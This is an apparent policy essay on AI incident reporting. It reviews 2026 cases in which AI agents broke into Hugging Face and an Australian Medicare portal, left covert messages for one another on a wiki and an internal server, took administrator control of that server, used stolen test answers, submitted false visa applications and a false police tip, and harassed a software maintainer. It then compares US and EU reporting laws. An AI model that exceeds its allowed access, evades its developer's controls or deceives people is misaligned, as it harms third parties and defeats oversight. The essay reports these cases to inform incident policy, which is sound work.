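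Companies can avoid reporting when the rule for what they must report is imprecise. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, which is reasonable when the thief cannot read the data, but companies also used the exemption when thieves had taken the encryption key too. In the car industry, federal requirements to hand over documents about safety defects were vague, and some manufacturers denied that a fault was a defect or was related to safety. One later recalled its cars for the same fault.

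A broad trigger is harder to evade but, as the Frontier Model Forum warned, it can produce so many reports that the useful ones get lost. European authorities already have this problem. One way to avoid it is to require reports only for a short list of clearly defined events and accept voluntary reports of anything else, as the European regulation does. Staff can add to the list when they learn of a new danger.

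A penalty for not reporting an incident works only if somebody might discover the omission. As with the officer who withholds a report, the penalty has to grow as the chance of discovery falls. If reporting an incident costs a company $100,000 (an invented figure) and the regulator finds out about one unreported incident in 50, the fine has to exceed $5 million. For near misses that nobody outside the company can see, even the largest realistic fine may be too small, so protecting whoever reports them is likely to achieve more.

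Penalties can also backfire. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that companies afraid of lawsuits may deliberately keep fewer records, which leaves them with less to report. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to keep logs.

Penalties need not apply only to people who fail to report, because a warning can also fail to arrive for other reasons. The preamble to the European regulation singles out those who misuse reports, retaliate against reporters, or fail to analyse or share the information they collect.

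Safe harbour and neutral recipients both reduce the fear of punishment, but only a safe harbour requires the reporter to trust an organisation that could punish her. The NASA scheme uses both, so its success does not show which matters more. The large number of European reports suggests that a neutral recipient is not essential when the law requires people to report, although those reports may be less candid. Because a neutral recipient removes the names, it is also harder to go back and ask questions. NASA can warn an airport about a confusing sign, but it cannot investigate a particular airline as the NTSB can.

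Feedback probably costs the least of the seven safeguards. The European regulation requires airlines to tell their staff regularly about reports that led to action, and asks authorities, where possible, to give feedback to people who reported directly to them. A short reply saying the airline had changed a chart would give a pilot evidence that her report was not a waste of time.

A duty to pass reports on would have helped United's warning reach TWA, but it would not have made the FAA change its wording. American law comes closer to requiring such changes when the NTSB makes a recommendation. The Department of Transportation must reply in writing within 90 days, saying whether it will adopt the recommendation and, if it refuses, why.

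## Who was told about the AI incidents of 2026, and when?

In several of the AI incidents of 2026, the developer found out what its own models had done only days, weeks or months later, whereas a pilot who flies too low often realises it soon afterwards and can decide whether to report it. The delay in telling the people affected therefore consists of *late detection*, the time between the incident and the developer's discovery of it, and *late disclosure*, the time between that discovery and the developer's first notice to them. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery shortens only late disclosure.

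| Incident | Happened | Developer knew | Victim or government told | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | Hugging Face found the break-in itself and told law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI admitted its role to Hugging Face on 20 July | 16 July (OpenAI's role: 21 July) |
| OpenAI agent breaches Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Services Australia 10 September, Australian Cyber Security Centre 15 September, prime minister's office 19 September | 24 September |
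| OpenAI agents write to a German wiki | Spring | Before the press reported it | European Commission, on an undisclosed date | Early September |
| Anthropic models apply for US visas | May (one), August (19) | By late September | From late September | October |
| Anthropic model sends police a false tip | July | By late September | From late September | October |

### The break-in at Hugging Face

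Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring, and its staff used AI to reconstruct more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of days. On 16 July the company published *Security incident disclosure* (2026). It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and credentials, and had reported the incident to law enforcement. It could tell that AI agents had carried out the attack, but not which model they used.

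OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a worried customer asking whether the attacker had reached its data. An alarm went off at OpenAI on 19 July, when agents in a cybersecurity test were interfering with its internal research systems. At first nothing connected this to Hugging Face. The two companies discovered the link on 20 July, when they compared the stolen credentials they had found. Hugging Face's investigators had also come across the name of an OpenAI server.

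OpenAI told Hugging Face about its role on the day it made the connection, and told the public on 21 July. Almost all of the delay in telling Hugging Face, about a week, was due to late detection. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said that OpenAI did not notice the attack until well after Hugging Face had contained it and somebody had alerted the FBI. OpenAI's own dates are consistent with this.

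The week looks worse in light of what OpenAI staff had already seen. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August:

| Date | What OpenAI staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent was exchanging messages with other agents through an internal software server, and agents were reaching the internet without permission | The team's observation did not reach the leaders who later handled the July outage |
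| 27 June | A security tool detected agents probing the research network | On-call staff traced the activity to a cybersecurity test and advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | The agents had crashed the server and taken administrator control of it | Staff took the server offline, revoked credentials and blocked the flaws they had found |
| 7 July | | Cybersecurity tests resumed |

The agents were back on the internet by 8 July and inside Hugging Face's systems three days later. OpenAI wrote in its accompanying summary, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), that the leaders responsible for the July response had not known about the agents' message board or understood its significance. No secrecy rule kept the information from them. MI5's most serious mistake before the Manchester Arena attack was also internal. A duty to report to outsiders would not directly have fixed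 either problem.

OpenAI conceded that some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". It had also run these tests without the monitoring it uses in its products. It said it wanted to measure the models' full ability to attack computer systems, which safeguards would have hidden. But when it later applied its product monitoring to records from the incident, the system flagged many of the dangerous actions. A monitor that alerted staff without blocking the agents need not have distorted the measurement. Detection was therefore late partly because OpenAI chose to run the tests without this monitoring.

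OpenAI did share one piece of information quickly. On 6 July, the day after it discovered that agents had taken control of the server, it told JFrog, which makes the server software, about the flaw the agents had used. Security teams have long had a routine for reporting flaws to software makers, but OpenAI had no comparable routine for telling outsiders that its agents were breaking out of their tests. At that point it also did not know that any outsider had been harmed.

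The public learned about the incidents in stages. In its first statement, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) described its findings as preliminary and did not mention the warnings in May and June. On 28 July it added, without naming the services, that the agents had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four services, and said it would keep notifying the services' owners directly. The same day, Reuters reported that Modal Labs, a cloud computing provider, was one of the companies affected, and Fortune (2026) confirmed this. Modal said that its platform was never compromised, and OpenAI later explained that the agent had broken into an application run by one of Modal's customers.

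The warnings in May and June became public only in the August report, about five weeks after OpenAI's first statement on 21 July. OpenAI may not have connected the warnings by then, and an early statement with gaps is more useful to other companies than a complete one a month later. The August report still identifies one of the affected services only as "Organization 1". The owner of that service can act on a private notice and may prefer to stay anonymous, but the service's other customers cannot check whether they were at risk.

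Publicity about one developer's incident seems to have led others to speak up. In the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and Meta both said that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Perhaps the attack prompted them to search their own records, or perhaps OpenAI's admission made their own less embarrassing. In either case, they might not have spoken as soon if the attack had not become public.

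### The Medicare portal

On 24 July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's signals intelligence and cybersecurity agency, published advice to organisations about the Hugging Face incident. An OpenAI agent had broken into the Medicare statistics portal five weeks earlier. The directorate did not know this and, as far as the records show, neither did OpenAI.

OpenAI found the breach because the Hugging Face attack led it to search old test and training records for other misconduct by its agents. By Australian dates, it took at most 54 days to detect the breach and at least 29 more to disclose it, 83 days in total. The often-quoted figure of 84 counts from 18 June, the date in the United States. A 72-hour reporting deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before detection.

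OpenAI's explanation that it spent the 29 days checking the facts is partly reasonable. It may well have taken weeks to look for signs that the agent had seen credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in. But Services Australia could have started fixing the flaw without waiting for those answers.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about the delay and the way OpenAI gave notice. According to Tom's Hardware, he said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, of his disappointment, and that Altman had acknowledged the company's procedures were "not up to scratch". His deputy, Richard Marles, called the situation "fundamentally unacceptable" but said the breach's effect was relatively minor. The files were not particularly sensitive, and the government has since published the information.

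On 6 October OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry. He said the company had learned it was "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). He promised to notify affected parties immediately in future and update them regularly. OpenAI was also reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025, so more old incidents may come to light. By 6 October it had contacted more than 100 organisations worldwide, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026). Far fewer cases are publicly known, although some of the contacts may have concerned trivial events.

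The Australian government then took two weeks to tell the public. Services Australia confirmed the flaw on 15 September, but the prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the AI Safety Institute did not learn of the breach until 19 September. The minister responsible, Katy Gallagher, said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave officials a technical briefing on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). Albanese announced the breach two days later, Australian time.

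So the government also waited until it was sure of the facts. Its delay did less harm than OpenAI's, because members of the public had nothing to repair, and announcing an unfixed flaw could have invited other attackers. Officials' messages show they also worried that OpenAI might announce the breach before the government was ready, according to Information Age. The messages, which run to almost 100 pages, came out on 23 November after a senator asked for them. Without them, outsiders would know far less about how long each office took.

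A taskforce is now reviewing whether the government's processes suit AI incidents. Albanese said he knew of three other Australian websites that OpenAI's agents might have used. Marles said the agents' activity on those sites appeared "entirely normal" and involved only public information, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. This shows why a developer might want to investigate before warning anyone, since an agent visiting a government website is usually doing nothing wrong.

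### The German wiki

OpenAI at least agreed that there was an incident to report in the Hugging Face and Medicare cases. Its agents had also written roughly 18,000 posts to a dormant German-language wiki in the spring. Reuters reported this in early September, and said that OpenAI officials had known and chosen not to disclose it.

OpenAI confirmed the episode. It said the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The delay in informing the public was therefore a deliberate decision about what counted as an incident. The European Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki but would not say when, according to Fortune's *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki* (2026). Without that date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI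 informed the Commission before or after Reuters published the story.

OpenAI's distinction has some logic, since posting on an abandoned wiki does much less damage than stealing credentials from a company's servers. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* also points out that the episode does not fit neatly into the categories in the EU code of practice that OpenAI has signed. But the same behaviour, agents finding an unauthorised place to leave messages for one another, came before the Hugging Face break-in. Someone who had heard about the wiki in the spring would have had a reason to ask whether agents were doing this elsewhere.

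OpenAI acknowledged the wiki case after somebody else had made it public, and CNA names an intrusion into RubyGems, a store of software packages for programmers, as another such case. It is therefore hard to judge how much OpenAI would have disclosed without outside pressure.

On 16 September OpenAI published its rules for disclosing misalignment, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, together with six cases. Misalignment here means that a model acts against its developer's or user's intentions. Any employee can flag a case, and investigators decide whether it affected outsiders and whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Complex cases, including those where OpenAI may have to notify a third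 party, have no fixed deadline. By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases, most from May or June.

The Medicare breach was not among the first six, although OpenAI had emailed Services Australia six days earlier. Tom's Hardware suggests that the rules allow such delays for security reasons. The delay is defensible because Services Australia had confirmed the flaw only the day before. A victim should hear about a flaw as soon as possible, but the public should often hear after the victim has fixed it. The deadlines that Gulf News describes are for publication, so meeting them would not guarantee that a victim heard in time.

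### Visa applications and a false tip

The affected agencies in Anthropic's cases were American. Its Claude models submitted one visa application to the State Department in May and 19 more in August. In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic began telling the government about these incidents in late September.

On 9 October Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about things Claude had done on real websites during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but it cut off live internet access for all its internal tests. Fortune reported in October that the Philadelphia police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

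Anthropic was late both to detect the police complaint and to disclose it, and the remedy depends on how long each delay lasted. If it found the tip in late September and reported it within days, it needed better monitoring, but if it found the tip in July and waited, it needed a reporting deadline. Similarly, if Anthropic had known in August about the May visa application, it might have prevented the other 19. If it discovered all 20 together, a rule requiring it to report incidents after discovering them would not have stopped them.

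Minor incidents like these are easy for the recipient to miss. The tip ended up as spam, so the police had little reason to look into where it came from. Services Australia had not noticed the agent in its portal either. Hugging Face, a technology company, did notice that agents had attacked it, but even it could not identify whose they were. Public agencies that run ordinary websites will often depend on the developer to tell them about an incident.

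A false visa application or murder tip can still waste officials' time, and can do more harm if somebody believes it. The agency needs to know which submission was false so that it can discard it, and a general public report in October is no substitute for a message to the right office identifying the entry.

### When the government runs the test

In July the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The model had internet access, and the test ran without the usual cybersecurity safeguards. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted.

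The government already had the records of this incident because the institute was running the model. The outsiders who needed the information were the project's maintainer and users, and a law requiring developers to notify government would do little to help them. Like OpenAI in the Medicare case, the institute was operating an agent that had acted against someone else's system.

In October the institute published its own inquiry, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. It replayed the scenario and found that the model was no less likely to attack when told that the target was a real, unrelated person. Anthropic published a separate assessment and called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Because the two organisations had different interests, readers can partly check each account against the other. But both had reasons to limit their share of the blame, since the institute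 had set up the test and Anthropic had trained the model.

### What companies tell investors

These are the cases that became public, and they attracted unusual attention. A broader 2026 study traced 307 AI incidents at 21 listed companies and found that the companies had disclosed seven of them, about 2%, in securities filings.

The number is small, but the companies may not have been required to disclose the other 300. A listed company in the United States has to report a cybersecurity incident to investors only if it is material, meaning that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Many AI incidents cost a large company almost nothing. To use invented figures, disclosing seven would be a fairly good record if 10 of the 307 had been material, but a terrible one if 100 had been. The study's headline count does not show how many were material.

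Filings are also addressed to investors, so a company might have told a victim or regulator the same day without ever mentioning the incident in a filing, or filed promptly without telling the victim. The count of seven also does not separate late detection from late disclosure.

Researchers outside a company can also trace only incidents that have left evidence they can find. Any such list would have missed the Medicare breach until September and the 20 visa applications until October. A study of listed companies also leaves out developers that were privately owned when the incidents happened. The 2% figure is best read as evidence that securities filings are a poor place to look for AI incidents, and that investor protection rules cannot be relied on to bring them to light.

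## What must AI developers report, and can the recipient pass it on?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, California was the only US state with a law in force that required AI developers to report the most dangerous incidents to the government. New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, but those laws take effect on 1 January 2027, and Congress had passed none. OpenAI admitted its role within a day of working out what had happened, though the California law may not have required it to tell anyone.

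### Three state laws with one definition

California's *SB 53* (2025), New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* require a *frontier developer* to report any *critical safety incident*, which all three laws define using the same four categories. A frontier developer is a company that trains a model using more than 10^26 calculations, a threshold that only very large training runs reach.

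| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that it occurred | 72 hours after having reason to believe that it occurred |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | The state emergency agency and the Attorney General |
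| Content | Date, why the incident qualifies, a short description, whether it involved internal use | The same | The same |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Public access | Exempt from the public records law | Exempt | Exempt |
| Who else may receive the report | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies | "Other governmental entities" | Legislature, Governor, federal government, state agencies |

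If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws require the developer to tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's governor signed the final text in March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's governor signed on 6 July, five days before the Hugging Face break-in began, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Some of the Illinois duties start a year later than the rest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that large developers need not publish a safety framework until 2028, but the reporting section is not delayed.

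When a reporting deadline starts matters as much as its length. OpenAI spent 29 days checking facts before it told Services Australia about the Medicare breach. In California, a company could argue that it has not "discovered" a critical safety incident until it has finished checking. New York and Illinois leave less room for this argument, because their deadlines start once the company has enough facts to reasonably believe an incident has occurred.

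### Did OpenAI have to report the break-in?

Mackenzie Arnold and Stephan Llerena tested the break-in against the four categories soon after OpenAI's first statement. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, conclude that a duty to report is doubtful. Three of the categories require harm on a scale that the break-in did not cause:

| Category | What the law requires | The break-in |
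|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), alters them or takes them, and this results in death or bodily injury | Nobody was hurt |
| Catastrophe | Harm from a "catastrophic risk", meaning a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or destroying more than $1 billion of property | The harm was far smaller |
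| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | OpenAI arguably lost control, but nobody was hurt |
| Deception | A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, under further conditions | Doubtful |

If a foreign spy copied a company's most capable model, the company would not have to report it under the model-weights category until somebody was injured. Arnold and Llerena want laws to cover model theft even if nobody has been harmed yet.

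The remaining category is deception. An incident qualifies only if a frontier model used deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour, and in a manner that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

*Did the agents deceive OpenAI?* They got around restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers. This looks like cheating, but they may have been using every available means to finish the task, and in July the public did not know whether they had tried to hide anything. OpenAI's August report adds that agents had exchanged messages through an internal server and taken administrator control of it. This is good evidence that they subverted controls, which they could have done without deceiving anyone.

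The behaviour probably occurred outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI had designed the test to measure how well the agents could attack computer systems in a closed environment, and Arnold and Llerena found no sign that it had planned for an attack on a real company. The law refers to deceiving the developer, which the test did not set out to measure, so OpenAI would have a weak argument if it replied that a hacking test is meant to elicit hacking.

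*Did it demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk?* Arnold and Llerena think this is the hardest condition to meet. The agents showed that they could carry out an attack without human help, but most improvements in AI models also raise the possible consequences of misuse. The break-in caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the deaths or billion-dollar losses in the definition.

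A regulator could argue the opposite from the same text. The agents carried out a cyberattack without meaningful human supervision and evaded their developer's control, which are two of the three kinds of conduct that the laws list as able to create a catastrophic risk. The word "demonstrates" also covers what an incident reveals about the future, so the small loss at Hugging Face need not settle the question. But the laws give no baseline for "increased", and a court could reasonably accept either reading.

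The company first decides whether it must report an incident, and the test favours not reporting because all its conditions must hold. If its lawyers thought each of the three disputed conditions was 60% likely to hold (an invented figure) and treated them as independent, the chance that all three held would be about 22%. Arnold and Llerena object that a company has no duty to report until it knows whether its model deceived it and how dangerous this was, although a report is meant to help establish those facts. A cautious company might file anyway, since the form is short and stays out of public records.

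An earlier event at OpenAI may fit the deception category better than the break-in does. On 5 July, staff discovered that agents had taken over the server. If that had counted as a critical safety incident, the California deadline would have been 20 July, nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. A 72-hour deadline would have been 8 July, three days before the agents got in. Even with a report by 8 July, none of the three laws would have let the recipient halt the tests, and nobody yet knew that Hugging Face needed a warning.

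The Medicare breach and Anthropic's visa applications also hurt nobody, so only the deception category could cover them. California's emergency office must publish anonymised totals of the incidents it has reviewed. The first report is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. A total of zero would suggest that the definition misses the kind of incident developers had in 2026, or that developers chose not to report them.

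### What a report contains, and what silence costs

A developer that does report has to supply very little. Arnold and Llerena list what a date and a "short and plain statement" would leave unanswered about the break-in: how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions and incentives the agents had, which safeguards OpenAI had removed, how long the company took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before. The August report and the outside investigation answered many of these questions, but OpenAI provided both voluntarily. The state laws let a developer amend its report when it learns more but do not require it to. The 2022 federal act on cyber incidents does require updates.

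New York may require more in future, because its new office can write rules, including on what a developer must supply after an incident. SB 53 gives California's emergency office no comparable power.

The three laws also require large developers (those with annual revenue above $500 million) to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The summaries are due every three months by default. A state could learn from them about a dangerous unreleased model before anything went wrong. But they cover only the assessments a company has made, and Arnold and Llerena warn that companies have a reason to do fewer or less thorough assessments if a law sets no minimum standard for them.

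The penalties for failing to report are small and apply only to large developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report, but face no fine under these laws if they don't. In the earlier example, reporting an incident cost a company $100,000, so a $1 million fine would outweigh that cost only if the state discovered more than one in ten unreported incidents.

The three laws keep reports from the public, but none includes a safe harbour that would stop the state from using a report against the company that filed it. In Illinois the report goes directly to the Attorney General, the only official who can sue for the penalties. New York's office must consider sending reports to the state's Attorney General. A developer that files on time complies with the reporting rule, but its report could reveal that it broke its own published safety framework, which is a separate violation.

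Employees can report dangers that their company does not disclose. California and Illinois forbid frontier developers from punishing certain employees for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about a serious danger or a breach of the law. This protects only staff responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although both states have broader whistleblower laws for other employees. New York's act has no whistleblower section.

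### What Europe requires

The European Union's AI Act sets two reporting duties. Article 73 applies to *high-risk systems*, such as software that screens job applicants or helps to control a power grid. Article 55 applies to *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, the EU's term for the most capable models. Their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets deadlines for these reports.

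| | Article 73 | Article 55 and the code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Little practical effect, because the EU has postponed the rules on high-risk systems, in most cases to December 2027 | The duty has applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to impose fines since August 2026 |
| Trigger | Death or serious harm to health, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of fundamental rights law, serious harm to property or the environment | The same kinds of harm, and under the code serious cybersecurity breaches too |
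| First report | 15 days, or 10 for a death and 2 for critical infrastructure | Under the code, the same deadlines, and 5 days for a cybersecurity breach |
| Recipient | The national regulator where the incident occurred | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| Later reports | A complete report after an incomplete first one | Under the code, updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident |
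| Maximum penalty | National law sets it | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Reports under the code should include the chain of events, the model involved, the harm, the company's response and an analysis of the cause, so they would answer many of the questions that the American forms do not. The code also covers cyberattacks that injure nobody. If it covered the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI had until 25 July to report, five days after it learned that its agents were responsible. But one of the two models involved was unreleased, and a company could argue that the Act does not apply to a model it has not yet put on the European market.

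The size of the fine may matter more than the wording. For a hypothetical developer with a turnover of €20 billion, a 3% fine would be €600 million, hundreds of times California's maximum. OpenAI's report to the Commission about the German wiki is only weak evidence that broad categories and large fines lead developers to report doubtful cases, because the report's date is undisclosed.

### Who may pass a report on?

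If the Medicare breach had counted as a critical safety incident under California's SB 53, OpenAI would have had to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services by 27 August, because its security team had a record of the intrusion by 12 August. That deadline fell two weeks before the company emailed Services Australia. SB 53 lets the office or the Attorney General send the report to the legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies, but not to a foreign government or the victim. The federal government could have told Australia if California had chosen to pass on the report, but SB 53 requires neither step.

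Illinois has the same list. New York's law allows its office to send reports to "other governmental entities" but does not define the term, which could include other states and perhaps foreign governments. None of the three laws requires a developer or a state to notify an organisation harmed by a model, except where the 24-hour rule for imminent danger happens to have that effect.

The developer cannot veto any of this sharing, so the laws stop well short of originator control. California and Illinois tell officials to "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety and national security before they send a report on. New York says only that its office may consider these risks. A cautious official reading the stricter wording may decide it is safer not to share the report, as FBI and Justice Department officials did when they applied the wall more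 strictly than the law required.

The tightest limits apply to the summaries of risk from internal use. California and Illinois may give access only to staff with a "specific need to know", and the provisions that let them send documents onward mention incident reports but not these summaries. New York expressly allows its office to pass them on. Arnold and Llerena find the restrictions confusing, because unreleased models are the most likely source of information that matters to national security, and states seldom have the staff or expertise to judge it. They argue that a summary kept in an Illinois agency is much less useful. Restricting access may lead developers to describe dangers more frankly, but New York's approach protects them from public disclosure while still letting a competent agency see the warning.

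The wording may also affect incident reports. California and Illinois apply the need-to-know limit to "any reports related to internal use" of models, and the incident form includes a question about whether an incident involved internal use, as the break-in did. The express power to pass on incident reports probably overrides this limit, but a cautious official has another reason to hesitate before using it.

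The federal government can also keep information from California. SB 53 does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a contract between a federal body and a developer, so a secrecy clause in a defence contract might override the duty to report. All three states may let developers comply with an equivalent federal reporting rule instead of the state's own, if one is ever created. New York would still require developers to send it copies of their reports at the same time as they send them to the federal authorities. California's law does not require copies, so the state could stop receiving incident reports that it is now entitled to.

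Europe comes closest to requiring authorities to share incident information with each other. Article 73 of the EU AI Act requires a national regulator that learns of a serious incident to notify the Commission immediately, whether or not the regulator has taken action. Article 78 requires everyone who applies the Act to protect trade secrets and other confidential information, but it does not stop authorities from issuing warnings. For some systems that police, border or asylum agencies use, a recipient must consult the authority that supplied the information before disclosing it if disclosure would endanger security, but does not need that authority's consent.

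Article 78(5) lets the Commission and member states exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have an agreement that guarantees adequate confidentiality. Arnold and Llerena want the United States to use this provision because the AI Office will receive reports that matter to American security. Neither side would have to send anything, and a California agency could not send its own reports in return.

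American authorities have no general duty to tell one another about AI incidents. The 2022 cyber act's 24-hour rule for passing reports to CISA could cover a break-in by an AI agent, but it is not yet in effect. Within the Justice Department, prosecutors and other staff should notify a new task force about AI investigations at its request, according to Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force also absorbed an earlier one set up to challenge state AI laws in court. California's emergency office would therefore be sending its reports to a federal government that may want the courts to strike down the law they were made under.

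### The White House demand

On 9 October the Super Intelligence Force, a White House body that President Trump had announced five days earlier, told AI companies that they must disclose incidents immediately and move quickly to repair any harm. (The administration now calls artificial intelligence "super intelligence".) Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026) first reported this in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, after Anthropic disclosed the visa applications. In *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, Hoefer (2026) thinks the reporting requirement may matter more than the applications themselves.

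The Force called reporting a national security obligation. But its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) quotes a warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". A White House statement cannot by itself create a fine. Congress would have to authorise one, or an agency would have to find the power in an existing law and normally consult the public before making a rule.

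Officials then began to design the process that companies were already supposed to be following. At its first formal meeting, the Force gave the job to Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official. The next day three federal agencies published voluntary practices for handling incidents, Hoefer reports. On 17 October Jay Clayton, who leads the Force, still described compulsory reporting as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). The Force has 120 days to send the President its recommendations, so they are due in February 2027.

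The companies still have reasons to comply. They sell to the government, and in September they signed voluntary safety standards at the White House. On 3 December they agreed dates with the administration for audits and internal controls. The milestones listed in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) do not include a deadline for reporting incidents.

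The Force is also not a neutral recipient. Its leaders include Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The FTC can pursue a company that has misled the public about its safeguards. Clayton has described the government as "the cop on the beat" and said that developers are responsible when their products hack somebody. If his intelligence staff classified what a company told them, a hospital or a state agency might need a clearance or a tear line to learn of it.

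Some officials seem to have noticed that fear of punishment could stop companies from reporting incidents. *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a news page from the software vendor Emergent, reports that the Force is urging agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents. If so, this is a request, and a developer could not rely on it in court the way airlines and pilots can rely on the written rules of the NASA scheme. It also would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs.

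### Congress and the channel with China

Other federal rules cover only parts of the problem. In September CNA listed securities rules on cybersecurity incidents and state and federal laws on leaks of personal data. A developer that sees alarming behaviour in a test may have no duty to disclose it if the test caused no data breach, investor loss or consumer harm.

Two bills before Congress, the AI Incident Reporting Act and the FRONTIER Act, had not become law by early December. CNA describes one proposal that would make companies report dangerous AI behaviour, such as attempts to evade human oversight, before it causes harm. Another would let the Commerce Secretary demand evidence that developers were taking reasonable precautions. Bills that have not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

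The next Congress may be more willing to act. Democrats won both chambers in November, and more than half of voters in an exit poll said that AI and data centres had weighed heavily on their choice (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). But some incoming committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. Sales found much the same motive in intelligence agencies, and here it could lead several committees to write separate reporting rules, as happened with cyber incidents.

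In September 2026 the United States and China also agreed on a channel for AI incidents. If an American company's agent accidentally broke into a hospital network in Shanghai, the US government could use the channel to explain that it was not an attack, but only if it knew about the intrusion. The company might have no enforceable duty to tell any federal agency. If it reported to California, the state would not have to pass the report on. Chinese investigators might find the agent first, as Hugging Face did, and have to guess who had sent it.

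The US government might also hold back part of what it knew. A full explanation of how the agent got in could reveal what an unreleased American model can do, and the Chinese government would have the same reason to say little about its own companies' models. A notice written like a tear line, naming only the affected network and the weakness, would reveal much less.

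## What do AI developers and governments share voluntarily?

The three state laws on AI incidents do not require a developer to warn other developers, whose models may have the same weakness. Six of the largest developers have agreed to exchange some warnings among themselves, and the US government has set up or promised several voluntary channels.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

All the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed an information-sharing agreement in March 2025, after about a year of working out with their lawyers what they could tell one another. It is voluntary and covers three kinds of information, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*:

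- *Vulnerabilities* are weaknesses that let someone defeat a model's safeguards or corrupt its behaviour. An example is a *jailbreak*, a way of getting a model to do something its developer has tried to block.
- *Threats* are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it, including who is behind them and what methods they use.
- *Capabilities of concern* are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping to make biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks or acting without human direction.

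Members could share many security incidents under these headings, although incidents are not a separate category. For example, when OpenAI staff noticed agents reaching the internet without permission in May 2026, the company could have warned the other members about it as a capability of concern. Nothing public shows whether it did, and the agreement did not require it to.

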